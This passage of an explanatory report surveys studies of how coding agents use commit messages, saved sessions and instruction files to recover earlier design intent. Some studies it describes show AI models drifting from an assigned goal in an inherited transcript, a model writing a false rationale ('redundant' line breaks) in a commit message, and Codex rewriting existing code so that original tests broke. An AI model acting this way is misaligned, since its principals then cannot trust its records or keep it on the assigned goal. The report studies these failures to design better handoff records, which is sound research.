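For the first two models, the history led to about one more successful repair in every 20 attempts. The results for the other four are less certain. MiMo gained ten patches with the history and GPT-6-Luna lost two (73 repairs instead of 75). A second attempt at each patch could have changed either result.

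All six models fixed the failing tests more often with the history, but five of them also broke working tests more often. GPT-6-Luna broke working tests in 43.3% of its attempts with the history and 34.0% without it, so its success rate fell even though it fixed more of the original failures. Some of the added breakage may be because agents changed the code more often. Qwen3-Coder-Next left a change in 63% of its attempts with the history and 56% without it. That can't explain much for GPT-6-Luna, which changed the code almost every time in both conditions. Perhaps an agent that knows the suspect commit undoes it too quickly and removes something that other tests rely on, but the researchers didn't test this.

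### A call worth keeping

The researchers also compared individual attempts to see how agents used the history. One involved pydantic-xml, a Python library for reading and writing XML.

An agent added a call to `consume()`, which marks part of an XML document as processed so that the parser doesn't later report it as unexpected input. But `consume()` also empties that part of the document, and the agent had placed the call before the code that reads the contents, so a test failed.

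In one attempt without the history, Qwen3-Coder-Next inferred the call's purpose from the documentation in the code but removed the call anyway. The failing test then passed, but three others failed because the parser now reported processed elements as unexpected.

In one attempt with the history, the same model read the commit message to find out why the call was there. According to the message, processed elements should no longer count as unhandled input. The model then read the code that checks for unexpected input, kept the call, and moved it after the code that reads the contents. All the tests passed.

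Removing the call, like replacing Ruth's pause with code that resends refused messages, solves the visible problem but brings back one that somebody had already solved. The message in the history helped the agent avoid this mistake, perhaps by making the call's purpose harder to overlook. It didn't supply a missing fact, since the agent without the history had also found the purpose. The two attempts could also have differed by chance, because the researchers deliberately chose patches where the outcomes differed.

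### Line breaks that were not redundant

In poethepoet, a tool for running a project's routine tasks, an agent deleted code that adds line breaks at the end of the help text, which caused eight tests to fail.

In its first attempt without the history, Nemotron treated the code that trims spaces and line breaks from text as the cause. It removed two trimming calls, including one to `rstrip()`, and fixed none of the eight tests. None of its three attempts without the history fixed all eight.

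With the history, all three did, without breaking anything else. In the first, the agent inspected the suspect commit and restored the deleted code. In the third, it also suspected `rstrip()`, but it left the call alone after checking an earlier version and finding that the call wasn't new. An agent with only the current files can see the suspicious call but not the missing lines, so Nemotron's mistake without the history is understandable.

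But the commit message was false. DeepSeek's model had called the line breaks "redundant" because "callers already handle line breaks."

Qwen3-Coder-Next also worked on this patch with the history. In one attempt, it found the deleted code and repeatedly proposed restoring it, which was the correct repair. Each time, it returned to the commit message and raised the possibility that the tests should change instead. It also kept recounting the line breaks, and it reached the 80-step limit without changing any code. In a second attempt with the same commit and message, it raised similar doubts but eventually restored the code, ran the tests, and fixed all eight.

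A human newcomer might also have hesitated, since a stated reason for deleting something is normally a reason not to put it back. But the diff and the tests were better evidence than the message. The tests had passed until this commit, and restoring a few lines to see whether they pass again takes little effort. The first attempt failed because the agent kept weighing the explanation instead of trying the repair.

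### How much of the gain came from the history?

Agents that had the history also had the result of the bisect search, and the researchers didn't test the two separately. The closest comparison is with two other patch-splitting tools, Armchr and Atomizer, whose histories included messages but no suspect commit. With these histories, Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate rose by 1.9 percentage points and Nemotron's by 0.5 and 1.5. With RucTangle, the two models' rates rose by 4.4 and 5.2 points respectively.

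Knowing which commit to suspect may therefore account for most of the benefit. This comparison is also confounded, because the histories differed in quality. In a separate test on 131 patches, about a quarter of the histories from Armchr and Atomizer contained at least one version that couldn't run.

Jiang and colleagues also merged neighboring commits at random until half as many were left, then searched for the suspect again. On 150 patches, Nemotron's success rate fell from 34.9% to 31.8%. This suggests that smaller commits help, but merging commits also makes the search result less precise.

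The messages are a bigger problem for studying design intent, because DeepSeek's model wrote them afterwards and inferred the reasons from the patch and the surrounding code. The experiment therefore tests whether one model's guesses about a change help another model repair it, not whether agents benefit from what an earlier instance wrote about its own work.

A real earlier instance might have written better messages because it had its task in its context, or it might have recorded the same mistake. If the agent deleted the line breaks because it believed they were redundant, its own message would have accurately recorded its design intent but been just as misleading about the code. A successor needs to know both what the earlier instance believed and whether it was right.

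The commit history is also unusually useful for the repair task, because a failing test shows that something is wrong and bisect can trace it to a commit. Someone who wonders why Ruth's nightly run is slow has no failing test to search with.

### Finding where to work

An agent has to find the right file before it can work out why the code is the way it is, and the evidence that history helps is more straightforward for finding files. In *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) added a searchable collection of up to 7,000 earlier commits, with their linked issues, to an agent's usual tools for exploring code. They also gave it summaries, written by a language model, of the 200 files that developers had edited most often.

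The researchers tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from 12 Python projects. The agent, which ran on the 2024 model GPT-4o, had to name the files that needed changing. Its first five choices included all of them for 71.6% of the tasks without the additions, 74.3% with the commits alone, and 76.5% with both.

In one task, Django, a framework for building websites, left necessary import statements (lines that load other code) out of certain program files it generated. Without the history, the agent traced the problem through several files but stopped too early. Searching the commit messages for "migration" and "import" brings up earlier fixes to the same part of Django. A message that explains nothing useful can still help an agent find such fixes if it contains the right words.

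But in the projects with fewer than 10,000 commits, the share of tasks where the agent found the right files fell from 67.4% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues suspect that these histories contained too little relevant information and distracted the agent. The group had only 46 tasks, so the drop amounts to six tasks.

They also describe a clear correlation between longer histories and larger gains, but their figures don't support it well beyond that group. The largest gain, 16.7 points, was in pytest, which had only 18 tasks and the shortest history of the seven projects they list separately. The agent could search at most 7,000 commits, so the rest of a longer history couldn't have helped it.

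Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Code Agent Can Grow Alongside You with Structured Memory*, tested their system MemCoder on the same 500 tasks, this time counting completed fixes. A language model reads the message and diff of each earlier commit, then writes keywords, a description of the problem, its root cause and a summary of the solution. The agent can search these entries, but only those for commits older than the issue it is working on.

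| What the agent had (all with DeepSeek-V3.2) | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No history | 68.4% |
| Original commits | 73.0% |
| Commits with the model's descriptions added | 76.4% |
| The full system, which also writes tests and a checklist from earlier fixes | 77.8% |

The original commits helped by 4.6 points, and the added descriptions by another 3.4. The second gain may come from finding better matches rather than from explaining the reasons behind old changes, because MemCoder's search uses only the keywords and the problem description. The root causes are also the model's own inferences, and Deng and colleagues didn't check them against what the developers had thought. The false message in poethepoet shows that such an inference can be wrong even when the diff is available.

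More history wasn't always better, either. When the agent could search only once, on a sample of 200 tasks, the gains slowed after about eight results. With far more results, it solved fewer tasks.

### When the text is wrong

Outdated comments mislead human readers, and several experiments have tested how false text affects models. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) asked 17 models to predict the output of short Python programs directly, without working through them in writing. Inserting comments that contradicted the code lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 13.5 percentage points, even though the code contained everything they needed.

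A plausible falsehood can do more damage than an obvious one. On human-written programs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost about 7 points when the comments were plainly wrong, and 32 when they gave a plausible but incorrect hint about the answer. The false message in poethepoet was also plausible.

These models are from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones probably do better, because larger and newer models in the study tended to be more robust. Writing out the reasoning also helped. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023) found a similar difference between models. Comments that described a faulty version of the code tended to mislead smaller models, while OpenAI's Codex still wrote fewer bugs with such comments than with none.

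Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were less affected by most kinds of misleading text. But they used two to three times as many tokens to resolve the contradictions, and one of them, QwQ-32B, sometimes produced over 12,000 unnecessary tokens. Qwen3-Coder-Next had a similar problem in poethepoet, where it identified the right repair but ran out of steps before making it.

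In *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026), weaker models wrote better code when they started from a stronger model's comments about the solution, but only if the comments were correct. The incorrect comments came from harder problems, though, which may account for some of the difference.

All of these tests concern what code does, so a careful model can find the contradiction by tracing the program. A false reason for the code is harder to catch. If someone had written "protects our own server" next to Ruth's pause, tracing the program would not have shown that the comment was wrong.

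An outdated instruction can waste an agent's time without making its work worse. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied files such as AGENTS.md, which an agent reads in every session and which tell it how to work in a repository. The instruction file in a project named pyflow contained a command for running some of the tests. Those tests moved to another folder in July 2026, but nobody corrected the command, even though people edited the file twice more.

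The researchers planted small bugs and asked agents to fix them. With the outdated instruction in place, the agents ran the old command in 78 of 80 runs. The command found no tests, but the agents often passed its output through a second command that shortens it, and the computer reported success because the second command had worked. As a result, Claude Sonnet 5.5's first check of the repair tested nothing in 19 of its 40 runs.

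The agents usually noticed that the line was outdated and found the tests within a few steps. Across all the experiments in the study, they fixed the bug in nearly every run, so someone who looked only at the results wouldn't notice the outdated line. Sonnet took about two extra actions per run because of it. No agent corrected the file, so the next instance would run into the same problem.

The damage is greater when the instruction is about how to write the code and nothing fails if the agent follows it. Mehtiyev and colleagues describe an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues in which agents chose between two implementations. Without a written standard, the agents chose the better one 33% of the time. They chose it every time when a standard recommended it, and never when the standard recommended the worse one.

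### Copying a choice without its reason

An agent can also pick up an earlier choice from the code when nobody has documented it. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a small task-management program and asked four agents to add a feature that they could write in either of two ways, both of which the hidden tests accepted. For example, the program could return a task's ID as a number or as text.

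With no similar code to look at, all four agents preferred the same option in each of six such pairs. When all the existing code used the other option, they switched to it in 359 of 360 trials. The agents had no way to tell whether the existing code reflected a real requirement or somebody's habit.

The researchers had told the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, so this result is weak evidence of deference to the past. It mainly shows that agents are good at recognizing a convention. When the existing code was inconsistent, in 96% of trials they followed the three files that dealt with the same kind of data, and in 4% they followed three equally similar files about another kind of data. In some cases, moving a single example from one file to another changed the result from 0% to 100%.

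An agent that added a newsletter to the library's program would probably copy the two-second pause that Ruth put in the reminder code to stay within the provider's limit. But if both jobs ran at once, together they would exceed that limit.

A written rule easily overrode the existing code. Zhu and colleagues gave two of the agents code that used one option throughout, but wanted them to use the other. Without guidance, the agents never chose the desired option. They produced working code with it in 59 of 60 trials when a sentence named it and gave it priority over the existing code, and in 38 when they had an example without such a sentence. A false sentence could presumably be just as effective, so errors in written records are more worrying than oddities in the code.

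### Taking over a mistaken goal

The worst thing a fresh agent could inherit is probably the wrong goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (the standing instructions given at the start) told the agent to maximize profit. During the simulation, the agent also received messages urging it to favor environmentally friendly companies, which in this simulation meant giving up profit.

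Over 30 steps, the older model GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal in response to these messages. The newer models tested hardly drifted when they ran the fund from the start. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after step 30, with its whole transcript in their context, and continue for ten more steps.

Several models now continued in the wrong direction. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly moved even further from the assigned goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally seemed to recognize the goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal.

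In a second version, the instructions told the agent to reduce emissions at first and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini again ran the first part, and the newer models replaced it ten steps after the switch was due. When the first phase was long, only GPT-5.1 fully recovered every time. Most of the others correctly identified the assigned aim and put new money into profitable companies, but they kept the environmental shares that GPT-4o-mini had bought, so their portfolios still partly served the aim it had pursued.

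A coding agent could do something similar by writing new code to the user's specification while leaving the earlier instance's detour untouched. But the experiment didn't involve a repository, and the new model received the old transcript as if it were its own past. A fresh agent may find a progress file easier to disagree with. The system prompt also stated the right goal throughout, and a successor with only the repository wouldn't have that prompt.

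The effect depended heavily on the setting. When Menon and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simulated emergency room, where the agent sorted a queue of patients by an assigned rule, most models recovered completely after taking over. They suggest that the simpler task may have made the right action more obvious. They ran only ten simulations per test in the fund and five in the emergency room, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

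The earlier study they built on, Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025), offers a likely explanation. Filling an agent's context with a long stretch of one repeated token before the test caused less drift than filling it with a conversation in which the agent's own replies all followed a pattern, even when those replies were random sentences. Agents therefore seem to drift more because they continue the pattern in their context than because they forget a distant instruction, so a longer context window wouldn't solve the problem.

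Menon and colleagues also tested whether a model would abandon its own earlier goal. They had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the GPT and Gemini models and the reasoning version of Claude did switch. The researchers had suspected that a model would be especially inclined to follow its own messages, but they didn't run a comparison in which another model had written the same history, so the result doesn't show whether it matters that the history came from the same model.

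### Has anyone asked the successor what its predecessor wanted?

None of these experiments tested whether a fresh agent could correctly state what the earlier instance was trying to achieve. Such a study may exist, but these measured repaired tests, located files, investments or effort.

KC and Budathoki studied takeovers that would have suited such a test, but every successor already knew the aim from the original task, and they scored only the resulting code and the effort. With free-form notes, the Gemma model solved 13 of the 181 interrupted tasks that it had failed with the repository alone, but failed ten that it had solved without notes. The scores can't show whether it misread its predecessor's intent in those ten cases or failed by chance on the second run.

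The code that Jiang and colleagues used could support part of a better test. In each round of SWE-CI, one agent writes requirements and another carries them out. If the published runs include these requirements, researchers could ask a fresh agent to infer them from the patch and compare its answer with the originals. This would test whether the fresh agent can recover the assigned aim. To test the same for the pursued aim, researchers would also need the log of the agent that wrote the patch, which might show whether it deleted the line breaks in poethepoet by accident or because it thought they were redundant.

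## What should one agent instance write down for the next?

The developers Al Safwan and colleagues studied had the most trouble finding constraints, rejected alternatives and side effects. People seldom record these or how finished the work is. A handoff record is most useful if it starts with this information, because the next instance can often work out the goal from the diff.

An agent has most of this information in its context when it commits, so writing it down takes seconds. It is less clear how much of the record a successor will use, or whether it will still be true when the successor reads it.

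### One change, three messages

Suppose an agent had fixed the library's reminders instead of Ruth. It also tried resending, got the account locked and settled for the pause, then sent 40 test messages at the new pace. It could leave a bare commit message:

```
Add pause to reminder loop
```

It could give the Goal and the Need:

```
Pause between reminder emails so the provider accepts them all

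Only 30 of 143 readers received Monday's reminder. Fixes #212.
```

Or it could add what it learned along the way:

```
Pause between reminder emails so the provider accepts them all

Only 30 of 143 readers received Monday's reminder. Fixes #212.

Constraint: provider accepts at most 30 messages a minute
Constraint: library cannot change its contract before July
Rejected: resend refused messages | account locked for an hour
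Rejected: bulk service | costs extra, needs a new contract
Maturity: stopgap, review after the July contract
Side-effect: nightly run takes about five minutes longer
Tested: sent 40 messages at this pace, none refused
Not-tested: another program sending from the same account
```

| A successor's question | Bare message | Goal and Need | Full message |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the pause for? | No answer | It gets every email accepted | It gets every email accepted |
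| What went wrong without it? | No answer | 113 readers got no reminder | 113 readers got no reminder |
| Would one second be enough? | No answer | Only in issue 212 | No, the limit is 30 a minute |
| Could the program resend refused messages instead? | No answer | No answer | No, the provider locks the account |
| Did the author mean the pause to last? | No answer | No answer | No, only until July |
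| Can a newsletter program use the same account? | No answer | No answer | Nobody has tested it |
| Has the library signed a new contract since? | No answer | No answer | No answer |

Only the full message would stop a successor from trying to resend again. A successor can't answer the question in the last row from any commit message, but one who reads the full message will at least know to ask it.

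The "Tested" line should give the specific result rather than a verdict. In the earlier example of the disabled test, the progress file correctly stated that all tests passed, but "41 passed, 1 skipped" would have taken no longer to write and would have revealed the problem.

The "Rejected" lines carry a different risk because an agent required to fill them in may name an option that nobody considered, much as Argus described alternatives for commits that had none. The field should therefore be optional, and an agent that tried the rejected option should record what happened.

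### Formats for recording decisions

Architecture decision records, which Michael Nygard popularized in 2011, are the oldest of the formats in use here. Each is a short document with a title, the context, the decision and its consequences. It usually covers a choice that affects the whole system, such as which database to use. Stetsenko objects that these records are too coarse for most decisions, such as how one function handles errors, and that separate files easily go out of date. The library might have a record for its choice of mail provider, but probably not for a two-second pause.

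In the closest thing to a test of these records, Falessi and colleagues found that students made the usual choice more often when they had the documented goals and alternatives. However, those documents had a different format, and the experiment didn't test agents.

Lore, which Stetsenko proposed in March 2026, puts the reasons for a change in the commit message itself. It uses Git trailers, which are `key: value` lines at the end of a message, so that software can search them. The full message above borrows this format. Lore has keys for constraints, rejected options, the author's confidence, how much the change could affect, how easy it is to undo, what the author did and didn't test, and related commits. It has none for maturity or side effects, but teams can add their own, as in the example.

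Another key, "Directive", is for instructions to whoever changes the code next. In Stetsenko's sample message, a program handles a range of errors the same way because a login service reports expired sessions inconsistently. The directive is not to narrow that range without first checking how the service behaves. A developer tidying the code could easily make that change, since the broad error handling looks careless.

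Stetsenko argues that a commit message can't become outdated relative to its change, because Git stores them together. This is true of what the message says about the change, but a constraint it records can stop applying without any new commit. Somebody who squashes several commits may also drop their trailers, and a false message is hard to correct later.

Stetsenko has outlined a test of Lore but hasn't run it. Two teams would work on the same project for six months, one with Lore and one with ordinary messages, and researchers would count how often agents propose an approach that someone has already rejected.

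*Git Context Controller* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a system first proposed in 2025. The system gives an agent a folder for its notes, which holds a project roadmap, a summary of each milestone and a detailed log of what the agent saw, thought and did. The agent can also open a branch to try another approach without mixing up the notes.

On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Claude 4 Sonnet solved 67.2% without the system and 80.2% with the full system. With only the roadmap and summaries, it solved 69.1%. Adding the detailed logs and a command for looking things up raised this to 75.3%, so access to the details seems to matter more than having a summary. But the agent made about 111 tool calls per task, compared with 62 for the standard agent that the system extends, so some of the gain may come from the extra work.

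In these tests, an agent read its own notes during a single task. Wu and colleagues expect that a new agent could continue the work from the same folder, but they didn't test this.

KC and Budathoki tested takeovers with free-form notes and with structured notes that had fixed fields for changed files, test results, uncertainty and the risk of undoing the work. Across 181 interruptions, Qwen finished with a working solution 46.4% of the time with the repository alone, 51.4% with free-form notes and 50.8% with structured notes. Devstral's rates were 34.3%, 43.6% and 44.8%, and only Devstral's gains from notes were statistically significant. Having notes therefore seems to matter much more than their format.

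Takeovers just after a failed test took the most work because a successor with only the files couldn't tell which test had failed or what the latest edit was for. This is a good reason to record failed tests as well as successful ones.

### Saving the whole conversation

A project can also save each agent's session and link it to the commit it produced. Git-ai and Rekal, which Guo develops, both do this. After each commit, Rekal automatically stores the conversation with passwords and other secrets removed.

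In Guo's example, an engineer interrupts an agent to say that a program shouldn't retry failed deliveries after a fixed delay, because the retries would overload the receiving service just as it recovers. Nobody documents the reason, but anyone who later asks about the retries can find the remark in the saved session.

Guo tested several ways of answering questions from such a history, including single retrieval, which fetches the sessions that best match the question, and synthesis, in which a model gathers passages about a decision from many sessions and writes an account of how the decision developed. For comparison, Guo tried a structural map, which describes the project's parts and leaves out the sessions. A language model gave the resulting text 1 point if it judged the text sufficient to answer the question, half a point if partly sufficient and 0 if insufficient.

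| Method | Document collection: all questions | Document collection: "why" questions | Production software: all questions | Production software: "why" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single retrieval | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Synthesis | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Structural map | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

On the production software, synthesis scored 0.83 across all questions, while single retrieval scored 0.07. But most of these questions asked how the system works or which session built something. On "why" questions alone, synthesis scored 0.50 and the structural map scored a perfect 1.00, even though Guo says the map contains nothing about reasons.

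Each project had only 15 questions, and the averages suggest that only three of them were "why" questions, so a single answer could move a score by a third. Guo warns that there was only one judge and that most of the confidence intervals overlap. The judge rated whether the text was sufficient, not whether the reasons in it were true. Because there were so few questions and an author develops the tool, the results justify testing synthesis further but not relying on it yet.

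In one of Guo's cases, a developer wanted to know why the team had chosen one way of running large jobs over a managed service. Neither the code nor the three best-matching sessions explained the choice. A search with four terms found too little, but synthesizing 30 relevant passages from the history was enough to reconstruct the decision.

Adding more sessions can also lower scores. In a separate test with 12 questions, the structural map scored 0.63 by itself and 0.29 when Guo added the best-matching sessions without filtering out weak matches.

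Guo attributes most of the remaining failures to information missing from the sessions. A transcript doesn't include reasons the agent never put into words. Apart from that limitation, saving sessions helps because nobody has to predict which details a successor will need.

### Do instruction files help?

Agents read instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, so it is tempting to put everything a successor should know in them. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), 26.3% of 22,854 popular and active repositories have such a file in their main folder.

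Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agents on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from lesser-known projects whose developers had written files like AGENTS.md. Files written by a language model lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

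The generated files increased the cost of a task by 20% to 23% on average, and the developers' files increased it by up to 19%. The agents followed the files' instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python projects, they used it 1.6 times per task, and they almost never used it otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. Project overviews, which many of the files contained, didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner.

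Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found no measurable effect on success either. Claude Code solved 53% of its attempts without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex solved 59% without and 57% with. The near misses that Khatri examined came from implementation mistakes, such as connecting a check to the wrong place, rather than from missing facts about the project. But with 17 tasks, the study had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference.

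Telling the agent that tests are slow did seem to help. The file in a compiler project included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about a quarter sooner, though this result comes from only five tasks.

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger saving. On 124 small changes from ten projects, Codex's median running time fell from 99 to 70 seconds with an AGENTS.md file, and the median amount of text it generated fell by 17%. The median total token count, which includes what the model read, hardly changed. The study didn't score whether the code was correct.

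The studies used different agents, tasks and measures of cost, so instruction files may save time on small changes but add cost on larger ones. None of the three studies tested design intent. The files mostly contained commands, conventions and overviews, much of which an agent can find on its own. Khatri leaves open whether a file would help if it contained facts an agent can't discover, such as the locked account.

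### The case against recording more

Design rationale researchers, such as Horner and Atwood, have long known that people are reluctant to record their reasons. Doing so interrupts their work and mostly benefits somebody else. It can also be difficult, as Sutcliffe and Ryan's designers found.

Ko and colleagues suggested recording answers on demand, once somebody has asked the question, which avoids writing pages that nobody reads. But the author must still be around to answer, and an earlier agent instance isn't. The nearest equivalent for agents is to save sessions and assemble an answer from them only when a successor needs it.

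Some of the difficulties people have with recording design intent nearly disappear when an agent does the writing. An agent doesn't need training in a notation or worry that a comment will make it the team's expert. It can also write the record before it loses the details.

Checking the record still takes a person's time, though, and Stetsenko concedes that people might approve poor messages without reading them carefully. An agent also can't always predict which details will matter, so it may fill a message with obvious ones and omit the one its successor needs. Whatever the successor reads also takes up some of its context. Each line in AGENTS.md does so in every session, while even a long commit message does so only when it is opened.

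The most serious remaining problem is keeping the notes up to date. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and all the existing code followed another. When agents added a feature, 90.1% of their choices matched the outdated file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

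Xu and Wu attribute this to how agents receive the two sources. The software passes the file to the model as an instruction, while the code arrives as the output of a tool. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that malicious text in a web page or file can't take control of them. As a result, a model can give a note describing the code more authority than the code itself.

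They then added a sentence to the user's instruction file, telling agents to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation and to report the conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. But in every project, the file was the outdated source. If a team had written down a better convention but hadn't yet updated its code, the same sentence would lead agents to keep following the old convention.

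Agents can do some of the upkeep too, but not reliably. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) records 118 agent failures, nearly all from six weeks in a personal repository that three AI tools edited daily. Outdated documentation was the largest category, with 48 failures, although a single day of checking turned up 35 of them. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 audited the documentation for outdated statements, it found on average half of the known ones.

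Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also repeated five tasks that had once gone wrong, with and without the rule or automatic check added afterwards. Sonnet 5.5 finished four of them. In three of those, the old mistake didn't recur even without the fix. In the fourth, the agent again left outdated counts in the documentation unless an automatic check stopped it, and the check worked every time. Three runs per condition in one person's repository are weak evidence, but they suggest that some rules about an agent's behavior become unnecessary when the model improves, whereas a better model would still need to be told a fact about a mail provider.

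### What to put where

No study has tested a complete set of records, but the evidence supports a rough division.

- **Commit message:** the Need, the constraints, the options the agent rejected and the results of its tests. These belong to one change, and the date shows the reader how old they are.
- **Code comment:** a short warning wherever an obvious improvement would do harm, such as "provider locks the account if we resend". A successor may edit the line without ever opening the history.
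- **Progress file:** unfinished work, failed attempts that never reached a commit, and the user's request in the user's own words. The original request lets a successor check whether the earlier instance strayed from it.
- **Instruction file:** only what every session needs and can't easily discover. A rule should come with its reason, so that a later reader can tell when to delete it.
- **Automatic test:** any constraint that a program can check. A test that imitates the provider's limit will fail if someone shortens the pause, whether or not they have read the notes.
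- **Saved session:** everything else, linked to the commit and kept out of the successor's context until it has a question.

A successor that finds an error in any of these should correct it before its session ends. None of the agents in Mehtiyev and colleagues' experiments did this.
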